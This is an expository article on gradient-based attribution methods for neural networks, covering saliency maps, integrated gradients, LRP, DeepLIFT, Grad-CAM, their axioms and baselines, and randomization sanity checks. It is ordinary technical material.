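# Gradient-based attribution as a basis for interpreting neural networks, and its limits

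## What a gradient measures and what attribution asks

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network does. Each method takes one output of the network and scores the things it depended on, using derivatives to estimate how much each contributed. These things may be the input pixels or words, the neurons and layers that processed them, or the examples from which the network learned. A hospital might use the scores to check whether an X-ray classifier relies on the lung or on a label in the corner of the film. The scores take little compute even for very large networks, which largely explains their popularity, but it is much less clear what they estimate.

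### The network and the backward pass

A network is a function $f$ of an input $x$ and parameters $\theta$. The input is a list of numbers that encodes an image or a text. The parameters are numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards. Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's numbers by parameters, adds them up, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Attribution explains a single number, which the researcher chooses, such as the score for the label "dog" or the loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer.

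The gradient of that number is a list of rates, one for each quantity the number depends on. Each rate is how fast the number changes as that quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. To compute the rates, the computer runs the network forward and stores every intermediate value. The backward pass then works back from the output one operation at a time, multiplying and adding rates by the chain rule, and gets all of them in one pass. Nudging each quantity in turn and rerunning the network would also work, but an image with a million pixel values would need a million reruns.

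The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) differentiates the function $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at $(2, 5)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1/2 + 5 = 5.5$. The variable $x_2$ affects $y$ through both the product and the sine, which contribute 2 and $-\cos 5$ (about $-0.28$), so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is about 1.72. A single backward sweep computes both derivatives, along with the derivative of $y$ with respect to every intermediate value, so it can score a network's internal components as well as its inputs.

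According to the survey, a full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as the usual figure. In the survey's timing test on a function of 50 variables, the backward pass took about twice as long as evaluating the function, and nudging the inputs took almost 29 times as long. The backward pass needs extra memory because stored values must be kept until it reaches them.

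### Training as a function

Training also uses the backward pass. It starts from initial weights (the starting values of $\theta$, usually random), takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The final weights depend on the data, the architecture (the layout of the layers), the initial weights, the order of the examples, and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and its settings, such as the step size.

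Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, write the whole training procedure as a function $A$. It takes a list $w$ with one importance value per training example, where 1 means ordinary use and 0 removes the example, and returns the trained parameters, $\theta = A(w)$. The trained network's output, $f(x; A(w))$, therefore depends on $w$ and has a gradient with respect to it, at least where training is smooth enough to differentiate. They fix everything else inside $A$, including the architecture, the optimizer and all the randomness. This is a sensible way to get a well-defined derivative, but that derivative carries no information about what a different random start would have produced.

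### Three questions with one form

Attribution can ask which inputs mattered, which components mattered, or which training examples mattered. For each question the simplest gradient-based answer is a product:

| Scored item | Gradient | Change it is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Input feature $x_i$ | $\partial f / \partial x_i$ | from its value in a baseline input to its actual value |
| Component with activation $a_k$ | $\partial f / \partial a_k$ | from its value on some other input to its actual value |
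| Training example $i$ | $\partial f / \partial w_i$ | from 0 (left out) to 1 (included) |

The baseline is a reference input, such as an all-black image, against which contributions are measured. Attribution patching, the usual quick method for components, computes exactly the product in the table. Influence functions approximate the gradient for training examples without differentiating the whole training run. Integrated gradients, a method for inputs, averages the gradient over points between the baseline and the input.

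The product is a first-order approximation. It multiplies the slope by the size of the change and ignores curvature:

$$f(x) - f(x') \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot (x - x').$$

The two sides are equal if $f$ is linear, but they can differ greatly if it is not. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes an image network that labeled a photograph "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values and summing the products gave only 0.000046. As the photograph brightens from black, the score jumps early and then levels off, so the slope is almost zero at full brightness.

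### Sensitivity, removal and share

Even where curvature is harmless, people confuse three quantities. Sensitivity is the gradient itself, the response to a small change. A counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if one thing had been changed, for example by removing it. Shares are portions of a total and must add up to it.

The function $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ has an output of 11 at $(1, 4)$. Its gradient is $(3, 2)$, so a small change in $x_1$ affects the output more than an equal change in $x_2$. However, $x_2$ contributes more to the output. Relative to a baseline of zero, $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes 8. These contributions add up to 11, and each equals the drop in output when that input alone is set to zero.

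Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same reversal with two investments. The first returns 1.05 dollars for each dollar invested, and the second returns 10. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000. The next dollar should go into the second, yet 105,000 of the total came from the first. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the units also differ, since a sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and a contribution in units of output.

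In a trained network, an input's gradient can differ greatly from its contribution to the output. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection whose equations are known exactly. The forecasts were nearly perfect. Across 500 states of the system, the paper compared plain gradients with scores from methods that weight the gradient by the input. The correlation between the signed scores lay between −0.08 and 0.02, and ignoring the signs raised it to 0.35 at most. The gradient would have been useless here as a measure of contribution, though this is one small system and the gap will differ elsewhere.

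### When effects do not add up

In the linear example, each input's removal effect equaled its share of the output. The two differ for $f = x_1 x_2$. At $(2, 3)$, the output is 6 and the gradient is $(3, 2)$, so gradient times input gives 6 for each input. Each score correctly predicts the effect of removal, because setting either input to zero reduces the output by 6. But the scores sum to 12, twice the output, so they can't be read as shares of it.

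The cause is interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another, so the separate effects do not add up to the total. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 6 when $x_2$ is 3 but does not change it when $x_2$ is 0. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines interaction by this dependence. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the mismatch between a joint effect and the sum of the separate ones. For two factors the definitions are equivalent, because if the effect of removing $x_1$ never depended on $x_2$, the separate effects would add up to the joint effect.

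Any division of the 6 between the two inputs depends on a convention. If both inputs start at zero, raising $x_1$ to 2 leaves the output at 0. Raising $x_2$ to 3 then increases it to 6, so $x_2$ seems to account for the whole change; in the opposite order, $x_1$ does. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input 3, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that it halves any term of the form $x_1 x_2$ in this way. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, where the output is also zero, the same method gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and 4.5 to $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

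Products like this occur throughout a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its attention layers, which determine how much information each position in a text takes from the others, multiply a query by a key, and these can both depend on the same activation. In a toy case from Edin and colleagues, the activation is 3, the query is 4 times that and the key is 5 times that, so their product is $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting the activation to zero would remove 180, but gradient times change gives 360. The estimate is wrong even though only one activation is removed, because that activation enters the product twice.

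Interaction between parts of a network can also hide their contributions. Edin and colleagues borrow an example from Judea Pearl, a theorist of causation, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would be fatal. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner, so neither appears responsible when each is tested alone. Redundant parts of a network behave the same way, and both ablation (switching a part off) and gradients can give near-zero scores to parts that together produce the whole result.

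### One subject or three

Three research communities developed these methods largely separately. Explainable AI studied input features, data-centric AI studied training examples, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside networks, studied components. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) classify several dozen methods by technique and argue that the three fields should count as one subject because they share techniques. All three use perturbations, such as covering part of an image, retraining without an example or overwriting an activation. All three also use gradients and linear approximations, which fit a simple additive model to the results of many perturbations. The classification also shows where one field could borrow from another. For example,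 second-order derivatives are common in data attribution and exist for inputs, but the paper lists no such method for components.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss the case against a common framework, which is that each field has its own purposes and competing methods. Component attribution competes with methods for pruning networks, for example, and data attribution with methods for choosing a small training set. They think a common framework can accommodate these differences, and they are probably right about the mathematics. Interactions also cause trouble in all three fields. But the three kinds of attribution differ a good deal in how easily anyone can check them.

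Input and component attributions can both be tested counterfactually, by making the change and seeing whether the scores predicted the result. This takes one more run of the network per change for inputs and about the same for components, though it is less clear what a change to a component means. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, define a component attribution as a set of scores whose sum predicts the output after any chosen subset of components is ablated. They test it by correlating its predictions with the results of ablations not used to compute the scores. They also warn that ablating a component is not equivalent to removing it, because setting its weights to zero pushes activations away from their usual values. The scores predict the effect of that disturbance.

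Testing an attribution to training examples requires retraining the model. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers delete random subsets of the training data, retrain the model each time, and take the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the output. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no better than chance.

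No set of attribution scores can perfectly predict the effects of interventions on a network unless the network is simple. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five input methods they compared, among them gradient times input and integrated gradients, predict the effect of removing every subset of features only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot represent interactions between features. Scores therefore succeed to varying degrees, and always with respect to particular interventions. Extending a correct prediction about changing an input value to the world that the input describes requires further assumptions about how the data came about, as Sarpong and Commey note.

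*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of intervention matters. Lee and colleagues trained small language models on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, scored blocks of data by differentiating through training, and then retrained without some of the blocks. The scores reached an LDS of 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 training steps in the larger model, but only 0.17 to 0.22 over a full run of the smaller one, where the calculation overflowed and they had to clip it. Within the short windows, blocks of worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful data, and their scores averaged nearly zero. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random.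 The near-zero average could not have predicted this result, although part of the gap may reflect format, since the test problems were laid out like the worked examples.

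## Attributing an output to the input

The simplest score for an input feature is the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. Researchers developed most of the other input methods to fix faults they had found in earlier ones.

### From the raw gradient to integrated gradients

If an image classifier were linear, with a score $w \cdot x + b$ for each class, the size of each weight would show how strongly the score depends on each pixel. In a deep network, the gradient plays the part of these weights for small changes to a given image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore scored pixel $i$ by

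$$M_i = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,k}} \right|,$$

where $f$ is the class score and $k$ runs over the pixel's red, green and blue values. A picture of these scores is a saliency map.

The maps tend to highlight the right object. Simonyan and colleagues turned them into bounding boxes and entered the 2013 localization challenge of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. With five guesses allowed per image, they failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is a decent result for a network trained only on labels, without object locations.

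A raw gradient measures sensitivity, though, and sensitivity can differ greatly from contribution. Gradient times input turns one into the other, exactly so if the model is linear:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The product of the gradient and the input also gives sharper maps, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. And if black is encoded as 0, black pixels always score 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

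Multiplying by the input does nothing about saturation, where the output has stopped responding to a feature that raised it earlier. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one nonlinear unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the raw gradient and gradient times input both attribute 0 to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The fireboat photograph had the same problem because its score flattened out at about a fifth of full brightness.

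Their repair, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and then multiplies by the distance each feature traveled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the saturation example with baseline 0, the point on the line is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is $1/2$. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

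The same calculation splits the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ between its two inputs. The line from zero passes through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3\alpha$ on the line and averages 1.5. Multiplying that average by 2 gives $x_1$ a score of 3. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which equals $2\alpha$ and averages 1, so multiplying by 3 gives $x_2$ a score of 3 as well. The two scores add up to the output of 6, unlike those from gradient times input.

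In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though a very nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$.

Researchers have used the method to find faults in networks. In a chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbors. They found that the architecture did not fully mix the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so the network treated atoms of the same type with the same bonds alike. In a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, the phrase "how many" correctly counted toward a numeric answer, but the name "charles" counted toward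 a yes-or-no answer. The chemistry case is more convincing because inspecting the architecture confirmed the fault that the scores had suggested.

### Noise and resolution

Saliency maps from raw gradients look speckled, with high scores on scattered pixels that look meaningless to people. The network may depend on those pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues thought it more likely that the speckle appears because the gradient fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They varied an image along a line so short that the images at its two ends looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along it correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel still changed a great deal.

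SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations out. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times and takes the mean of the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

A noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and beyond about 50 samples the maps hardly changed. The same averaging can be applied to integrated gradients or any other gradient method. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answer to compare the maps with, so they judged 200 images by eye and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent. This is weak evidence, since a map can become easier to read without becoming more accurate.

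Grad-CAM avoids pixel noise by not scoring pixels at all. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced it for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image and produce one grid of activations, or channel, per filter. It works on the last convolutional layer, where a channel may respond to something like fur or wheels and still records roughly where in the image it is. Let $A_k(u, v)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(u, v)$, and let $N$ be the number of positions. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, set it out, Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions and uses the averages as weights:

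$$w_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad M(u,v) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)\Big).$$

The result is a heatmap for the chosen class, so "dog" and "cat" can highlight different regions of the same photograph. In the user studies of *Grad-CAM*, the heatmaps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. The heatmaps are coarse because the last layer's grid has far fewer cells than the image has pixels. To recover fine detail, *Grad-CAM* combined them with existing pixel-level methods.

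### Changing the backward pass

Guided backpropagation produces sharp pixel-level pictures by altering the gradient calculation. Most of the networks in this section use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU passes the signal back if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise. An earlier visualization method, the deconvnet, instead blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the only difference between the deconvnet and the gradient calculation.

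*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as a combination of the backpropagation and deconvnet rules, in which a unit blocks the backward signal if either its activation or the signal is negative.

Because guided backpropagation blocks negative signals, it cannot identify features that lower the output, as Wang and colleagues note. It also inherits the saturation problem, since a unit that is inactive for a given input still passes nothing back. In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, and it was the worst at separating two objects in one image. The next section covers randomization tests of whether its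 maps depend on what the network learned.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps negative contributions and also tries to make the scores add up. It starts with the output score as the "relevance" of the output unit and hands this back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times its weight into unit $j$, and $s_j = \sum_k z_{kj} + b_j$ is the total that $j$ received including its bias $b_j$, the basic rule is

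$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{s_j + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(s_j)} \, R_j.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and gives the rule its name, ε-LRP. Another version, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives it, apart from a similar small constant, as

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+ + b_j^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^- + b_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,$$

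where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts. Suppose a unit without a bias receives contributions of 4 and −1, and has a relevance of 3. The ε-rule passes back 4 and −1. The αβ-rule passes back 6 and −3 if $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, or 3 and 0 if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. All three pairs add up to 3, so adding up correctly does not settle which pair to use.

The ε-rule fails on the saturation example. At $x = 2$ the hidden unit outputs 0, so the constant term receives all the relevance and $x$ scores 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes DeepLIFT, which handles this case by comparing every unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. Its "Rescale" rule replaces each nonlinearity's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the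 hidden unit's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, a ratio of $1/2$. Multiplying this ratio by the change of 2 in $x$ gives a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients.

DeepLIFT also treats biases more sensibly than gradient times input does. If a unit outputs $\max(0, x - 10)$, an input of 10.1 produces an output of 0.1. Gradient times input attributes 10.1 to $x$ and −10 to the bias, and both scores would drop to 0 just below $x = 10$. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 attributes 0.1 to $x$ and nothing to the bias.

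These methods look unrelated in their original forms. Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT are both ordinary backward passes with a different factor in place of each nonlinearity's derivative. Their result does not cover the αβ-rule, but the other backward rules fit in one table, where $R$ is the signal that reaches a ReLU from above, $z$ is the ReLU's input, $z'$ is its input on the baseline, and $r(z) = \max(0, z)$:

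| Method | Signal the ReLU passes back | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $R$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 | none |
| Deconvnet | $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0 | none |
| Guided backpropagation | $R$ if $z > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0 | none |
| ε-LRP | $R \cdot r(z)/z$ | multiply by $x$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $R \cdot \dfrac{r(z) - r(z')}{z - z'}$ | multiply by $x - x'$ |

One practical benefit is that a few lines of code can add either method to standard software, by overriding the derivative of the nonlinearity.

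### The axioms

With so many methods available, researchers needed some way to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle it. If a map looks wrong, the method may be at fault, but the network may also be relying on the wrong pixels. They proposed instead to write down properties that any good method should have, and to look for a method that has them all. These were the main ones:

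- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and give different outputs, that feature's score is not zero. A feature on which the function never depends scores zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, $f = a f_1 + b f_2$, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however their layers are built.

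Integrated gradients satisfies all four. Gradients and guided backpropagation violate sensitivity, as the saturation example shows for the gradient. DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance, because ratios of differences do not obey the chain rule when a network has several steps. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

$$f = r\big(r(x_1) - 1 - r(x_2)\big), \qquad g = r\big(r(x_1 - 1) - r(x_2)\big).$$

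The two functions are equal everywhere, and both output 1 at $(3, 1)$. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same values for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. The networks differ only in whether they subtract the 1 before or after the inner ReLU.

A score that changes with the network's wiring is clearly flawed if the goal is to learn which inputs the function depends on, but someone who wants to know how this particular network arrives at its answer might accept such a score, or even prefer it.

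Sundararajan and colleagues went further and argued that integrated gradients was in a sense the only reasonable choice. Any route $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input gives a "path method":

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\, dt.$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claimed that only path methods satisfy its axioms, and that among these only the straight-line path preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two features equal scores whenever swapping them never changes the function's output and the two have the same value as each other in the input and in the baseline.

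Both claims were wrong as stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, recount the counterexamples and repair the argument. The symmetry condition does not constrain features whose values differ, so a method can satisfy it by using a straight path whenever two features match and a bent one otherwise. To rule this out, they add affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that follow a single path on which no feature reverses direction, only integrated gradients satisfies both conditions.

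They also prove three other uniqueness results from different sets of axioms, but they do not conclude that integrated gradients is the best method for every purpose, and they expect that other reasonable axioms would exclude it and favor another method. This seems right, so a user still has to decide which axioms suit the problem. The impossibility theorems covered later show that the common axioms also have drawbacks.

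### Choosing the path and the baseline

All path methods satisfy completeness, so requiring the scores to add up doesn't determine which path to use. For $x_1 x_2$, raising $x_1$ first attributes the whole output to $x_2$, while the straight line splits it evenly. The main alternative to the straight line is the Shapley value, from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time.

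Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the entire output of 1 because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line. The Shapley value gives each feature $1/2$ because whichever feature switches from its baseline to its input value second produces the whole rise. They acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, in proportion to how often it appears in the product. The Shapley value again gives half to each, which they consider naive. For images, the Shapley value is much slower to compute, and it mixes input and baseline pixels into pictures unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey list further options,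 such as paths that adapt to the model and paths that gradually remove blur from an image.

The baseline matters at least as much. It should represent the absence of signal, and for images it is usually black. But integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline a black pixel scores zero no matter how the network uses it. Gradient times input has the same black-ball problem. A white baseline would give white pixels a score of zero instead.

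Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, argue that every fixed baseline makes an assumption of this kind. A black image implies that dark pixels do not matter, a blurred image that smooth regions do not matter, and random noise that fine grain does not matter. In one of their examples, integrated gradients with a black baseline missed the dark hull of a boat. They propose using the model to derive a separate baseline for each image, in three steps.

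They first change the network's weights $\theta$ by one step in the direction that most increases the loss on the image, so that the changed network has partly unlearned it:

$$\hat{\theta} = \theta + \eta \, \frac{\nabla_\theta L}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert}.$$

Next they search near the image $x$ for another image $x'$ to which the original network responds as the changed network responds to $x$:

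$$x' = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x; \hat{\theta}) \,\big\|\, F(x'; \theta)\big).$$

Here $F$ is the list of class probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The last step is to run integrated gradients from $x'$ to $x$.

Choi and colleagues tested the baselines by measuring how steadily the network's confidence rises along the path from the baseline to the image, where 1 means it never falls. On EfficientNetV2-S, a convolutional network, their method scored 0.95 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.28. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the scores were 0.89 and 0.71. A steady rise makes the integral easier to compute. But the method looks for a nearby baseline with low confidence, so the rise is largely built into the method and is little evidence that the attributions are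 right.

Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned against using an adversarial example as a baseline, meaning an image with tiny, carefully designed changes that make the network misclassify it, because the scores may then reflect those changes and not the content of the picture. An optimized baseline close to the original image carries a similar risk, although Choi and colleagues report that their baselines do erase or cover the important features. Making the baseline depend on the model is an improvement, but users still have to choose the step size $\eta$ and the distance $\varepsilon$.

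### When the methods agree

Despite their different origins, several of these methods often produce the same scores. Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, leaving aside the small constant $\epsilon$. The two match because $r(z)/z$ (see the table above) is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$, as is the derivative. If the network also has no biases, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same scores.

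Integrated gradients also gives the same attributions as them under these conditions. Without biases, dimming an image by some factor shrinks every activation by that factor and leaves the same units active. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the image, so its average along that line equals the gradient at the image. The methods differ in the saturation example and for the unit with a bias of −10 only because both include constant terms.

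Real networks usually have biases, so the agreement is only approximate. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT mostly came close to integrated gradients in the networks they tested and took less computation. It failed in a recurrent network for text, whose gates multiply activations together. They illustrate this with $r(x_1 - 1) \cdot r(x_2)$. At $(3, 2)$ the output is 4, but the Rescale rule with a zero baseline gives 4 to each input, so the scores add up to twice the output.

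Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove something more general. They take any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the zero-score half of sensitivity, and any function with continuous second derivatives. For any reference point $x_0$, the scores are then

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R_{x_0}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, and $R_{x_0}$ is what remains of $f$ after subtracting its linear approximation at $x_0$. The first term is gradient times input, measured from the baseline. The second is the method's own attribution of the curvature.

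For the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input $x = (2, 3)$ with a zero baseline, the first term is $(6, 6)$ when $x_0 = x$. Integrated gradients gives $(3, 3)$, so the remainder is $(-3, -3)$, half the size of the first term. When $x_0$ is $(1, 1.5)$, halfway between the baseline and the input, the first term is $(3, 3)$ and the remainder is zero.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also bound the remainder for inputs between 0 and 1. If a change to the function changes the scores by at most $L_x$ times as much, the remainder is at most $L_x d M / 2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $M$ is the greatest curvature of $f$ (the largest norm of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and that known problems of gradient times input may carry over to every method that satisfies them.

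The theorem supports this for nearly linear models. It is less informative for other models because the bound grows with both the curvature and the number of features, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 features. A smoothed version of the saturation example would satisfy the theorem with $x_0 = x$, but the remainder would make up almost the entire score.

### Transformers and language models

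All of these methods need an extra step for text, because there is no gradient with respect to a word. The network first converts each word or word fragment (token) into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the methods score these numbers. Adding up the scores within each embedding gives one score per token. The usual baseline is an embedding of all zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues found that this baseline works even though no actual word has that embedding. Their explanation is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

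Under LRP's standard rules, relevance also stops adding up from one layer to the next in transformers, because attention layers multiply activations by weights that depend on the input, and layer normalization rescales each token's features by their own mean and variance. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, most transformer versions of LRP therefore treat the attention weights and the normalization statistics as constants for a given input. Relevance then flows only through the values, the information that attention moves between positions. One version, AttnLRP, also propagates relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

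*Playing the Network Backward* compared holding attention constant with using ordinary gradients through the attention layers on the image transformer ViT-B/16. It used an extension of the αβ-rule and measured localization, which is higher when more of the attribution falls on the labeled object. The score was 0.711 with attention held constant and 0.624 with ordinary gradients. The best configuration beat every method in the comparison, including those designed for transformers, but it was chosen for its localization, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Localization is also an imperfect standard, because a network can legitimately use the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

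For language models, the same paper lists uses that go beyond heatmaps. Researchers have used attributions to find which attention heads retrieve information from the prompt and which draw on knowledge stored in the weights, and to steer a model's output toward its instructions or the evidence it was given. Relevance patching, a method for internal components, also uses LRP's rules. In such uses, holding attention constant leaves out part of a word's influence. A word may matter mainly because it makes the model attend to a different sentence, but with the attention weights fixed, that sentence gets the credit and the word gets none for redirecting the attention.

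## Testing whether input attributions reflect what was learned

A saliency map that highlights the dog in a photograph doesn't prove that the network recognized the dog. The dog is usually large, central and full of sharp edges, so a method that didn't use the network at all could produce a similar map. To test whether a map reflects what the network learned, researchers change the network, its training labels or the image, and check whether the map changes when it should.

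### Randomizing the weights and the labels

If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet. They replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the maps, then did the same to each block of layers down to the input, in 17 steps. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

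The plain gradient's maps and Grad-CAM's changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, and so did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. For example, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays as for a copy with entirely random weights. Grad-CAM's result is less clear, because by one measure of visual similarity its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

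Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network. The ranking of the pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Pixels on the bird still had large scores, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class had become arbitrary. The outline persists because both methods multiply by the input, whose structure dominates the product. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors in place of gradients.

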